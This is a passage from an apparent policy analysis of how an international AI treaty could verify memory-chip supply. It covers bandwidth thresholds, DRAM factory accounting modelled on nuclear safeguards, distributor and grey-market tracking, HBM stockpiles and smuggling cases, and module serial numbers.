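The December 2024 rule does not control HBM packaged with logic if the combined product is mainly a processor, because separate limits on computing performance may apply. An HBM stack with a few arithmetic units would presumably count as memory, while Qualcomm's planned AI250, which stacks memory directly with a processor, would presumably count as a processor. For products between these two, a company could choose whichever description led to the weaker control. A treaty could prevent this by applying both the memory and the computing thresholds to every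 combined product.

Phone memory may eventually exceed the density threshold too. Samsung has described a wide, low-power type of DRAM for phones, planned for about 2028, with more than 200 GB/s per package. It would exceed the threshold if the package were smaller than 100 mm². BIS has already recognised that some controlled memory may go into consumer electronics, in a temporary licence in the December 2024 rule for companies that make chips and devices in China for use elsewhere. Treaty negotiators might have to raise the density threshold or exempt memory that makers solder into phones, and each exemption would create another route for diversion.

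### Comparing the thresholds

The table summarises how each threshold would perform if a treaty used it to identify AI memory or the hardware that contains it.

| Threshold | Catches | Misses | Wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 GB/s per mm² in a package or stack | all current HBM; SPHBM4 | GDDR, LPDDR and DDR; HBM stacks in oversized packages | almost nothing today; possibly some phone memory from about 2028 |
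| More than 1,400 GB/s per processor | nearly all HBM accelerators; RTX Pro 6000; Crescent Island | RTX Pro 5500; cards with several small processors; memory that does its own arithmetic | RTX 5090 gaming cards |
| More than 6,500 GB/s per processor | the fastest accelerators, such as Rubin | H100, H200 and all the GDDR cards listed above | no consumer device listed above |
| Cell area below 0.0026 µm² or density above 0.20 Gb/mm² | factories that make modern DRAM of any type | older factories whose memory could still hold model data | most phone memory; PC and console memory made on recent processes |
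| More than 3,000 vias per die | HBM and SPHBM4 | GDDR, LPDDR and DDR | probably nothing at present |
| 54 TB/s per site, counting processors above 1,300 GB/s | large clusters of HBM or fast GDDR accelerators | small sites; clusters of slower cards; undeclared sites | some film studios and universities |
| 1,000 packages per buyer | large direct orders for GDDR or LPDDR | orders split between buyers; memory taken from finished products | electronics makers, shops and repair companies |

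## Verifying total DRAM output at the factories

Any of these thresholds that covers accelerators with GDDR or LPDDR also covers ordinary electronics. A treaty could avoid this problem by counting all the DRAM a factory makes, whatever its type, and requiring the maker to account for it. Wasil and colleagues propose similar inspections of chip factories in general to determine how many chips they produce. Memory suits this approach because few companies make it and its products are fairly uniform. But the factories make so much DRAM that even a large secret AI programme would need only a tiny fraction of it.

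### From bare wafer to packaged part

A DRAM factory buys bare 300-millimetre silicon wafers from specialist suppliers. Each wafer has an engraved identification code, and automated carriers move the wafers between machines in sealed boxes of up to 25. Hundreds of processing steps over about three months build up the cells and wiring. The factory's software logs every box at every machine so that engineers can trace defects.

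The finished wafers then go to a probe test, in which fine needles touch the contacts on each die and a tester checks whether the die's cells hold data. DRAM dies have spare rows and columns, so the tester can often repair a faulty die by switching in spares. The tester records which dies are good and which are bad in a wafer map. A saw cuts up the wafer on a sheet of adhesive film, and another machine picks off the good dies, usually leaving the rejects on the film.

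A packaging plant, which may belong to another company, connects the good dies and seals them in packages. After a final test, the maker sorts the packages by speed and marks them with part numbers.

Inspectors could count at several points along this path.

| Where | What inspectors count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Bare wafers entering production | No information about how many dies will work |
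| End of fabrication | Finished wafers | Same, though broken wafers are already excluded |
| Probe test | Good dies on each wafer | Relies on the maker's own test |
| Final test | Packages, by part number | Misses wafers and dies that leave before packaging |

Packaged chips are the easiest to identify, but a treaty that counted only those could miss very large sales. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* equates to roughly 40% of world output. According to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional*, these deals with Samsung and SK Hynix were for uncut, unfinished wafers. Inspectors would therefore need to record wafers as they leave the fabrication line and follow them to whichever plant cuts and packages them.

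### Calculating output in bits

Four numbers determine how much memory a factory makes:

bit output = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × bits per die

Yield is the share of dies that work. The table gives round values for a large factory making DDR5 or LPDDR5X on a recent process.

| Quantity | Typical value | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 100,000 a month | Count boxes and compare them with silicon purchases |
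| Dies per wafer | 1,300 | Measure a die |
| Yield | 88% | Retest a sample of dies |
| Bits per die | 16 gigabits (2 GB) | Test a packaged part |

A 16-gigabit die measures roughly 50 mm². A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 1,414 such dies, but about a hundred are lost at the round edge, leaving about 1,300. With these values, one wafer yields 1,300 × 0.88 × 2 ≈ 2,290 GB, and the factory makes about 2.75 billion GB a year.

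These values soon change. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that Samsung's 1c process gives about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a process at the same yield. New processes start with low yields, and installing new equipment can temporarily reduce the number of wafers a factory can handle. According to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：第2季DRAM產業營收季增59.5% 供給擴張仍不及需求成長*, the three largest makers plan to increase output in 2026 and 2027 mainly by moving to newer processes, with only small increases in wafers. An inspector who kept using last year's figure for bits per wafer could soon be wrong by several percent.

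Capacity is also a poor substitute for a count of wafers, because factories run at about 50% of capacity in a bad slump and up to 95% in a boom. Rißka, in *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail*, cites an analyst's estimate that the four largest makers will have a combined capacity of about 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026, but cautions that this is a theoretical maximum before yield losses. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* notes that capacity figures for China rest largely on anonymous reporting.

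Silicon purchases offer a rough check on wafer starts. The industry association SEMI (2026) counted 12,973 million square inches of silicon wafers shipped worldwide in 2025, and TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast* (2025) puts DRAM's share at 16%. At about 110 square inches per 300-millimetre wafer, DRAM would have used about 19 million wafers, or 1.6 million a month. The CSIS comparison for OpenAI's order implies 2.25 million a month. The figures may differ partly because they cover different years, or because one measures capacity and the other actual use, but this estimate is too imprecise to reveal a diversion of even a tenth of world output.

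Inspectors with access to the silicon suppliers' invoices could do much better, because five companies based in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea supply most 300-millimetre wafers. They would have to allow for test wafers, which factories use to check their machines and often polish for reuse. They would also need invoices from Chinese silicon suppliers, which are growing.

### Switching a line between memory types

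DDR, LPDDR and GDDR can share a production line. The type depends largely on the masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print circuits onto the wafer. A company that already makes both DDR5 and LPDDR5X can switch between them on the same machines.

Makers don't publish how long they take to switch between DRAM types. Switching takes at least about three months, because the factory can't convert half-finished wafers and new ones need that long to pass through the line. GDDR may take longer if its faster edge circuits need different transistors. A company making a type for the first time would also have to design the die, order masks and write test programs, which could easily take more than a year.

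*AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) notes that HBM comes from the same lines as other DRAM. HBM also needs additional equipment for vias and stacking, and makers that have it shift production between HBM and other DRAM as prices change. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 for 64 GB server modules began to earn more than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), which expected suppliers to shift production depending on how HBM price talks went. At SK Hynix, HBM took up about 30% of DRAM capacity in 2025 and may take nearly 40% by 2027, according to a Korean report relayed by TrendForce.

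Manufacturers also convert whole buildings to new uses. TrendForce relays a report that Micron was turning one of its Taiwanese factories into a packaging line. TrendForce's *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers* describes Samsung converting production lines as it concentrates on DRAM at its Pyeongtaek site. Inspectors would therefore need declarations for flash-memory lines and packaging plants too. Otherwise, a manufacturer could add DRAM capacity that inspectors don't count.

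The mix of products affects total output because a wafer of HBM contains much less memory than a wafer of DDR5. HBM dies are larger, so fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. Stacking causes further losses. If 99% of layers survive bonding, only about 89% (0.99¹²) of twelve-layer stacks work, and each failed stack wastes good dies.

HBM already needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, and Micron's operations chief says that this ratio increases with each generation (S&P Global (2026) summarises his remarks). A press estimate in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) gives a ratio of 1.7 for GDDR7. TrendForce's own forecasts imply a somewhat lower ratio for HBM:

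| End of year | HBM share of wafers | HBM share of bits | Wafers per bit, compared with other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

The last column is HBM's wafers per bit divided by the wafers per bit of all other DRAM. For 2026, this is (22 / 9) / (78 / 91) ≈ 2.9.

A factory that moved a tenth of its wafers from HBM to DDR5 would produce far more gigabytes without using any more silicon. A treaty should therefore count wafers and dies, which stay comparable when the mix changes, and convert them to gigabytes only at the end. Counting all output removes the need to decide which types of memory are dangerous, but inspectors would still have to record each wafer's type to do the conversion.

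### Material balance in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with a similar accounting problem. A plant that processes plutonium or uranium has to take stock at regular intervals, usually once a year, and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + production − shipments − closing stock

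Production here includes any material that arrives from elsewhere, and shipments include measured waste. If nothing has been diverted and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors compare the result with σ, the standard error expected from all the measurements combined. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have at least a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 3.3σ or more.

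If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg, the balance would reliably reveal only diversions above about 260 kg, while the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Gaps in the accounts can also have innocent causes. In 1994 it became public that about 70 kg of plutonium had collected inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant. The IAEA therefore combines accounting with seals, cameras and short-notice visits.

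### Closing the balance at a DRAM factory

DRAM is easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because machines can count wafers and dies exactly, while plutonium often moves through a plant as a liquid or powder that operators have to measure. Inspectors could keep one balance for wafers in the fabrication line, another for dies between probe test and packaging, and a third for packages.

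The typical factory described above would have about 300,000 unfinished wafers on the line at any time, in roughly 12,000 boxes. Inspectors could count the boxes and open a few at random. Finished stock is currently small, since makers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq. Inspectors would have more of it to count in a slump.

Yield causes most of the uncertainty. Suppose a factory starts a quarter with 100 million GB in stock, makes 686 million, ships 700 million and ends with 80 million. That leaves 100 + 686 − 700 − 80 = 6 million GB unaccounted for, enough for about 47,000 accelerators with 128 GB each. But if inspectors know the yield only to within 1%, their estimate of production could be off by 7 million GB, so the gap would not be evidence of cheating.

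### Memory for 100,000 hidden accelerators

A secret programme with 100,000 accelerators, each with 128 GB of LPDDR or GDDR, would need 12.8 million GB. Estimates of world DRAM output range from 40 billion GB a year, a forecast for 2026 relayed by TrendForce, to about 50 billion, the annualized rate for the third quarter of 2026. The programme would use about 0.03% of that output, and the difference between the two estimates is almost 800 times the amount it would need.

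The next table compares this programme with one ten times as large. The table assumes 2,290 GB per wafer, which fits LPDDR5X. If GDDR7 takes 1.7 times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, the wafer counts would be 1.7 times as high. The last two rows give the largest standard error at which a yearly balance would still reliably reveal the diversion.

| | 100,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
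|---|---|---|
| Memory | 12.8 million GB | 128 million GB |
| Share of world DRAM output | 0.026–0.032% | 0.26–0.32% |
| Wafers | 5,600 | 56,000 |
| Share of one large factory's yearly output | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| Largest acceptable error, one large factory | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Largest acceptable error, a maker with 5 billion GB a year | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A maker that produces 5 billion GB a year is about the size of CXMT. No one appears to have measured how accurately outsiders could verify a DRAM factory's yield. An error of 1% seems plausible for inspectors who have good access but rely on the factory's own tests. With that error, they would catch the larger programme if all its memory came from one factory, but could easily miss it if the maker spread the diversion across several factories. They would have little chance of catching the smaller programme.

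A factory could hide the memory by falsifying any of several records. The following table shows how large the false entry in each would have to be at one large factory over a year.

| False record | 100,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Yield understated by | 0.4 percentage points | 4.1 percentage points |
| Wafer starts left out | 470 a month | 4,700 a month |
| Wafers on a newer process declared as an older one | 670 a month | 6,700 a month |
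| DDR5 wafers declared as HBM | 710 a month | 7,100 a month |
| Closing stock overstated by | 1.7 days of output | 17 days of output |

The row on newer processes uses the 70% gain from 1a to 1c, and the HBM row uses a ratio of 2.9. Inspectors could catch false labels by examining a few dies under a microscope, and could count the stock. Yield is harder to check because it normally changes by more than 0.4 points as a process matures or a machine goes out of adjustment. A drop of 4.1 points at one factory would prompt questions, but spreading the same diversion across three factories would require a drop of only 1.4 points at each.

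Inspectors could try to reduce the error by adding up many quarters. If each quarter's error is random, the total over four years has one-fourth the relative error of a single quarterly balance, so a steady diversion would gradually become visible. But if a factory always reported its yield slightly too low, the error would be the same every time, and averaging would not remove it. More frequent balances also mean more false alarms. If each balance had a 5% chance of a false alarm, thirty factories with quarterly balances would produce about six a year.

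### Checking the rejects

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting hidden output if they examine the rejected dies as well as the totals. A large factory with a yield of 88% rejects about 187 million dies a year. To hide 12.8 million GB as lost yield, it would also have to declare 6.4 million good dies as rejects, making about 3.3% of its declared rejects false.

An inspector could pick rejects at random from the wafer maps and ask to see them. Any diverted die would be missing, and any good die that the factory had not yet removed would pass a retest. A sample of 90 has a 95% chance of including at least one false reject, and a sample of 11 would be enough for the larger programme. Sampling works far better than the overall balance, but it only catches diversions that the factory hides as lost yield.

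The factory would have to leave rejected dies on their film until the inspectors have chosen which ones to test. It could try to replace missing dies with defective ones, so the inspectors would need photographs or seals from the time of cutting. They would also need a tester they trusted, because a factory could program its own machines to fail good dies. Smaller makers or old factories might struggle to find the extra storage space, but consumers would not notice these measures.

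Even genuine rejects can be useful. Some fail only at full speed, and others have faults in one part of the die. Makers already sell some partly working dies at reduced capacity, and a state building its own accelerators could program the accelerators to avoid the faulty areas. If half of one large factory's rejects had half their capacity intact, those dies would provide about 94 million GB of usable memory, enough for 730,000 accelerators. A treaty should therefore require factories to destroy rejects once inspectors have taken their samples.

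Factory staff could also reveal a diversion. Hiding millions of dies would require help from test engineers, packaging staff and whoever altered the records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. A worker may notice an unexplained shipment long before the yearly balance shows a gap.

### Undeclared factories

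Accounting at declared factories can't reveal undeclared ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest that satellites could find undeclared chip factories by their appearance and heat. They note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan visits. Building a DRAM factory is expensive and takes scarce equipment. DQ India's *Memory industry to maintain cautious capEx in 2026* forecasts that the whole industry will spend $61.3 billion on DRAM facilities and equipment in 2026. A large secret project would therefore show up in toolmakers' sales.

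But a DRAM production line that supplied only a secret AI programme could be small enough to fit inside a research centre or a factory for other chips, where satellite images would show nothing unusual.

The total count could help reveal an undeclared factory if its memory reached the market. If phones, PCs and servers contained more DRAM than all declared factories had shipped, inspectors would know that at least one factory was undeclared. Physical evidence could be stronger, because even a single package would be suspicious if it contained a die design that no declared factory makes. A state that used all its hidden output in its own accelerators would leave neither kind of evidence.

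The method also doesn't show whether memory is meant for phones or servers, because memory counts as accounted for once the factory records its sale. A state that wanted 12.8 million GB could buy it through ordinary companies without any factory falsifying its records. Factory accounts would be useful mainly as a starting point for tracking sales, because buyers' records would have to add up to a total that inspectors had already verified.

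### Trade secrets

Memory makers guard their yields closely. A customer who knew a supplier's yield could estimate its costs and negotiate a lower price, and a rival could tell which processes were performing poorly. Governments would also object to disclosing yields. South Korea classifies advanced DRAM technology as a national core technology and restricts its export. China would worry that the United States could use CXMT's yields to judge which equipment controls were working. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

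Approximate versions of much of this information are already for sale. TrendForce's *4Q25 DRAM Diamond Datasheet* (2025) covers each company's wafer input, output and process technology, and Yole Group's *Market Monitor* includes bits per wafer. TrendForce's comparison of revenue from HBM and DDR5 wafers also used estimated yields. But a company can dispute an analyst's estimate or leave rivals unsure whether it is right. Figures verified by inspectors would remove that uncertainty, so the makers' objection still has some merit.

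Anyone who knows how many wafers went in, how many dies fit on each and how many good dies came out can calculate the yield, so leaving it out of the declarations would not keep it secret. Protecting it requires limiting who sees those numbers.

At plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, IAEA inspectors can enter the halls at short notice but follow agreed routes that keep them from learning how the machines work. DRAM inspectors would need to know whether a die had failed but not why, so they could similarly count boxes and take rejected dies without seeing machine settings or process recipes.

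A computer inside the factory could also calculate the balance and release only the gap and its expected error. Both sides would have to inspect the computer and trust its software. The factory could send inspectors a cryptographic hash of each day's data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered an entry. Inspectors could then ask to see a few entries at random and compare them with the wafers and dies on site. This would keep most of the data confidential, though each retested sample would still reveal a little about the factory's yield.

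## Distributors, module makers and grey markets

A factory's records cover only its own sale of the memory, so inspectors would need records from every company that owns it afterwards to trace it to a user. This is easy when a cloud company buys from Samsung and installs the memory in its own servers, because inspectors can compare the seller's records with the buyer's. But a small electronics company may buy from a broker that got the chips from another broker, possibly without either broker knowing who first bought them from the maker.

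### From the factory to the user

Cloud companies, phone brands and Nvidia mostly buy directly from the makers. According to TechInsights, long-term contracts are making large buyers less dependent on the spot market, where traders buy and sell at the day's price. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron's new agreements guarantee it at least $100 billion. This is about seven months of sales at the rate Micron (2026) announced in June. Customers have backed the agreements with $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, and must pay for the agreed amounts whether or not they take them, so a customer that ordered too much has a reason to resell.

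Module makers buy DRAM chips and mount them on boards. Their sales came to $21.2 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce figures reported by 蘇 (2026), in *AI搶DRAM！模組市場營收狂飆59% Kingston 穩坐龍頭*. Total DRAM revenue that year was about $154 billion, based on the quarterly figures in TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025), *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026):

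21.2 / (27.0 + 31.6 + 41.4 + 53.6) ≈ 14%

The share was also about 14% in 2024. It slightly overstates the amount of DRAM that module makers buy, because their sales include their own costs and profit.

Kingston, the largest module maker, had 62% of this market in 2025. The top nine companies had 81%, so inspectors could cover most of the market by auditing those nine. The others sold about $4 billion of modules, or about a billion gigabytes at a rough average of $4 per gigabyte. That is almost 80 times what 100,000 accelerators with 128 GB each would need. Modules contain mostly DDR, however, so a state would get host memory this way more easily than accelerator memory.

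Module makers also hold large stocks. Kingston built up its inventory in 2024 and 2025 and sold heavily when prices rose, while other companies stocked up on DDR4 because of tariffs and the end of its production. An inspector therefore could not assume that a company with a large stock of unsold chips was hiding something. The brand on a module may not identify its maker. 辛 (2026), in *连续23年领跑 金士顿稳居2025年内存模组供应商排行榜榜首*, notes that TrendForce's ranking includes modules that companies make for other brands.

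Authorized distributors have a contract with the memory maker and sell mainly to manufacturers too small to buy from it directly. CXMT, however, makes most of its sales through distributors. In replies to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, it reported 20.6 billion yuan of distributor sales in 2024. That was 85% of its total revenue, which 苏 (2026) gives as 24.2 billion yuan in *长鑫科技重启 IPO*. The share fell to 72% in the first half of 2025.

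A chipmaker that sells through distributors may still know who uses its chips. CXMT can name its main end customers and often knows why they return goods. But a direct buyer may be a reseller. GigaDevice, a Chinese chip company related to CXMT, buys LPDDR4X directly from it, does further design and processing, and sells the result as its own product.

Inspectors who recorded only deliveries would count chips twice when distributors returned them and CXMT resold them. In the first half of 2025, distributors returned or exchanged 232 million yuan of CXMT's products, about 2% of what they had bought, and CXMT resold 90% of these.

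Independent brokers have no contract with the maker. They buy surplus stock from manufacturers, distributors and other brokers, often on the spot market. An older TrendForce note, carried in I-Connect007's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways*, describes the spot market as too small to noticeably affect the makers' excess stocks. Analysts have usually put it at about a tenth of DRAM sales or less.

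Used equipment is another source of chips. In 2024, some module makers cut costs by buying more "server reball chips", according to TrendForce's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth* (2025). Recyclers remove these chips from old server boards and give them new solder balls so they can be mounted again.

The table gives rough shares of DRAM sales by value. Only the module makers' share comes from published totals. The estimate for distributors starts from CXMT, which has about a tenth of world DRAM revenue. Its distributors alone would account for about 7% of world sales if they still handled 72% of the company's sales. Direct sales are the remainder.

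| Route | Share of sales | Where records of the user stop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to cloud companies | 65–80%, together with the next row | The cloud company, which is the user |
| Direct to device makers | – | The shop or company that buys the device |
| Module makers | 10–15% | The shop or distributor that buys the module |
| Authorized distributors | 10–20% | The distributor's customer |
| Brokers and the spot market | perhaps up to 10%, mostly resales from other routes | The next buyer, often another broker |
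| Used equipment | unknown | The recycler, if it keeps records |

Shortages push more buyers toward the supply channels with the poorest records. At the end of 2025, cloud companies and the largest PC and phone brands had steady stocks, while module makers and makers of business servers faced severe shortages, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). A company that can't get memory from its usual supplier may buy from a broker without asking much about where the chips came from.

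### HBM stockpiles

China's HBM purchases in 2024 show how much memory buyers can acquire before a restriction takes effect. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in December. Its total, including other suppliers and routes, is 13 million. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks bought before December. The two figures for Samsung differ by 1.6 million stacks, enough for 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators.

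*Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, published in The Decoder, repeats the figures from Patel and colleagues. The AI Frontiers figures probably come from the same analysts, so the matching totals are not independent confirmation.

Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's Chinese customers passed their HBM stacks on to Huawei. Samsung and SK Hynix both say they stopped selling to Huawei after US controls in 2020, but Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that a TechInsights teardown found HBM from both companies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The teardown could not show how the memory had reached Huawei.

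It is also unclear how much of the stockpile is left. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, most of them the older 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. If a 910B uses four stacks and a 910C eight, these shipments account for

507,000 × 4 + 152,000 × 4 + 653,000 × 8 ≈ 7.9 million stacks

About 5 million of the 13 million stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 640,000 accelerators. Other Chinese companies may have used or kept some of these stacks, and some may have gone into faulty or unfinished accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI still describes HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production, so Huawei probably does not hold a large reserve. But an inspector with only public estimates could not rule one out.

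AI Frontiers recommends giving very little notice of new controls so that buyers have no time to stockpile. One government can do this with an export rule, but a treaty takes months or years to negotiate, usually in public. Buyers could stockpile in the meantime, so inspectors would have to rely on declarations of existing stocks. They could check HBM declarations against the makers' past sales, but declarations of ordinary DRAM would be much harder to check because it is already stored in warehouses worldwide.

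### HBM on simple processors

Stockpiling HBM before the controls took effect was legal. Afterwards, some HBM still reached China through the exemption for memory already attached to a processor. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, sold HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company, according to a SemiAnalysis report quoted in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. A packaging company then mounted the memory next to a cheap processor, and Faraday shipped the combined product to China.

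No published source appears to give the number of stacks. Patel and colleagues say they raised the matter privately in January 2025 and publicly later. Because the companies' revenue returned to normal, they believe the shipments stopped. They do not claim that all HBM smuggling has ended.

Analysts could see the HBM trade in company accounts because HBM is expensive and few firms handle it. Ordinary DRAM for a secret programme might also show up if one small distributor supplied all of it. The 12.8 million GB needed for 100,000 accelerators would cost about $195 million at the average price in the third quarter of 2026. If twenty distributors split that supply evenly over two years, each one's sales would rise by less than $5 million a year.

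### Modified cards and relabelled goods

Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards have shown that removing graphics memory is practical on a commercial scale. One of their best-known products is an Nvidia RTX 4090 with 48 GB of memory instead of 24 GB. Each card needs 24 packages of 2 GB, twice as many as the original, so a workshop that converts 1,000 cards needs 12,000 extra packages. There seems to be no public count of these packages, and the memory makers would not know about those taken from other cards.

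Smuggling cases from this period mostly concern complete accelerators. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At about $31,000 per accelerator, that would be roughly 5,000 accelerators, all with HBM.

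During the memory shortage, some customers also reported receiving old modules in DDR5 packaging. These were small retail frauds, and they do not show how much memory is traded under false labels.

There is no well-documented case of anyone smuggling GDDR, LPDDR or DDR to an AI programme. Buyers in China can order ordinary memory legally and so have had no reason to smuggle it, which means the lack of cases does not show that smuggling would be difficult. Patel and colleagues also consider GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for training leading models or serving them at scale, so Chinese companies have had more reason to look for HBM.

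### Identifying modules and dies

If inspectors could recognise individual pieces of memory, they would depend less on sales records. DDR5 and SOCAMM2 modules already carry a small identification chip, the serial presence detect (SPD) hub. When a computer starts, it reads the module's capacity and speed from this chip. Cox (2026) reports in *Rambus SOCAMM2 Delivers Low-Power LPDDR5X Memory Performance for AI Server Infrastructure* that the SOCAMM2 version also supplies telemetry (operating data such as temperature).

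The SPD data normally include the manufacturer, part number, production date and a serial number. A memory company could report the serial numbers it sold to each buyer, and software in a data center could list those installed. Inspectors could then check a sample in person. For example, 100 full NVL72 racks contain 28,800 SOCAMM2 modules. If 1% were missing, checking a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing module. The 288 missing modules, at 192 GB each, could supply 432 accelerators with 128 GB each.

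The standard data on a memory module are not cryptographically signed, so an operator could copy a real serial number onto another module. Inspectors could catch some copies by looking for duplicate serial numbers and by testing whether each module has the capacity it reports. A chip that signed its answers with a secret key would be harder to copy, but it would have to be built into new modules, and hundreds of millions already exist without it.

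Loose packages are much harder to tell apart. A processor can read the manufacturer and some technical details from an LPDDR or GDDR package, but the package usually has no unique number that a customer can read. The text printed on top shows the part number and often a production code, which thousands of packages may share.

A bare die has even less to identify it. An inspector with a microscope can recognise the design and so the maker, but every die of that design looks the same. Some makers record each die's production lot, wafer and position on the wafer in tiny fuses on the die so they can trace faults. Customers normally can't read this record, and they may not be able to test each die separately in a stack of sixteen.

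A module's SPD hub, the chip that stores its serial number, stays behind when someone moves the memory packages to another board. The four packages from a SOCAMM2 module then have no serial number, and the new module gets a new SPD hub with whatever data its maker writes there. Inspectors would notice the missing module at the declared site but could not recognise its memory at a secret one. If a data center removed old modules during an upgrade, inspectors would have to watch them being destroyed or track them to the next owner. Destroying them would waste usable memory and hurt the companies that buy it second-hand.

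A treaty could instead require makers to give every new die a serial number that customers can read. The industry makes about 50 billion GB of memory a year, which at 2 GB per die would mean 25 billion numbers. At 32 bytes each, they would take up 800 GB, which would fit in the memory of a single large server. But memory makers would have to change their designs and the standards behind them, and phone users might object to another number that could identify their devices. Inspectors would also still need to find the secret accelerators before they could read the numbers.

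### Reporting sales and checking customers

Reports from memory makers would cover only the first sale. Authorized distributors often tell makers who bought the memory, because they must do so to claim agreed discounts. A treaty could require copies of those reports. Independent brokers would have to keep new records. Module makers would have to report the chips they bought, the modules they sold and their stocks.

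Many companies already check their customers. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that US rules in 2024 added eight "red flags", warning signs sellers must look for, and required companies to take care that their goods did not go to forbidden users. AI Frontiers proposes another warning sign for orders in which HBM would be easy to remove from the finished chip.

Such checks can fail even when the seller has excellent records. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Particle.news identifies Sophgo, a Chinese chip-design company, as the intermediary. TSMC knew how many dies it had made and who had ordered them, but not who would use them.

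For ordinary memory, sellers would have to be exempt from checking buyers who order less than a set amount. If a treaty set the threshold at 10,000 GB a month, a company assembling 625 PCs a month with 16 GB each would reach it. A state could still buy enough memory for 1,000 accelerators with 128 GB each in one month by splitting the order among 13 front companies. US controls on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, have had the same problem. Since 2006, customers have had to show identification and may buy at most 3.6 grams a day, but methamphetamine producers have paid groups of people to buy small amounts from many shops. A shared register can reveal repeat buyers, but not necessarily buyers who act together.

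Whistleblowers could report illegal sales as well as false factory records. AI Frontiers supports large rewards for people who expose export violations, like those proposed in a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2025.

### Industrial chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar problem because ordinary industry uses many chemicals that can also be used to make weapons. The treaty groups these chemicals into schedules by risk and sets a reporting threshold for each. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must declare it, and a site that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to routine inspection. For thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can be made into mustard gas, the thresholds are 1 tonne for declaration and 10 tonnes for inspection,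 and they also apply to plants that process or consume it.

Countries also report their total imports and exports of these chemicals. The treaty's inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, can compare one country's exports with another's imports, although the figures often disagree for innocent reasons. The inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites a year out of several thousand.

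A memory agreement could copy much of this. Large buyers would report how much memory they used, small ones would be exempt, and governments would compare their trade figures. The convention also bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The MIRI draft's limit on computing similarly applies to accelerators whatever memory they use. Rules based on purpose cover goods that a list would miss, such as isopropanol, a common solvent and an ingredient of sarin. In 2019, a Belgian court convicted three companies of sending chemicals that included isopropanol to Syria without a licence.

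The Chemical Weapons Convention can exempt mixtures that contain 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. Industry uses up most of these chemicals, and phosgene is hard to recover once a factory has turned it into plastic. The DRAM in a gaming card, by contrast, stays intact for years. A treaty that exempted finished products would leave out a supply of memory that workshops already know how to recover.

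Making a weapon from industrial chemicals also takes further chemical steps, which can leave traces that inspectors can find in pipes, soil or waste. Memory needs no such change, since an LPDDR package works the same way in a phone and in an accelerator. Testing the package would therefore not reveal where it had been used.

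## Memory prices and supplier allocation as signals

DRAM prices are public, while sales records are confidential. A large secret purchase would leave less memory for other buyers and should push prices up, so inspectors could watch for unexplained increases without burdening civilian users. But prices also change for many other reasons, and inspectors would learn far more from memory makers' records of how much each buyer receives.

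### Contracts, spot sales and long-term agreements

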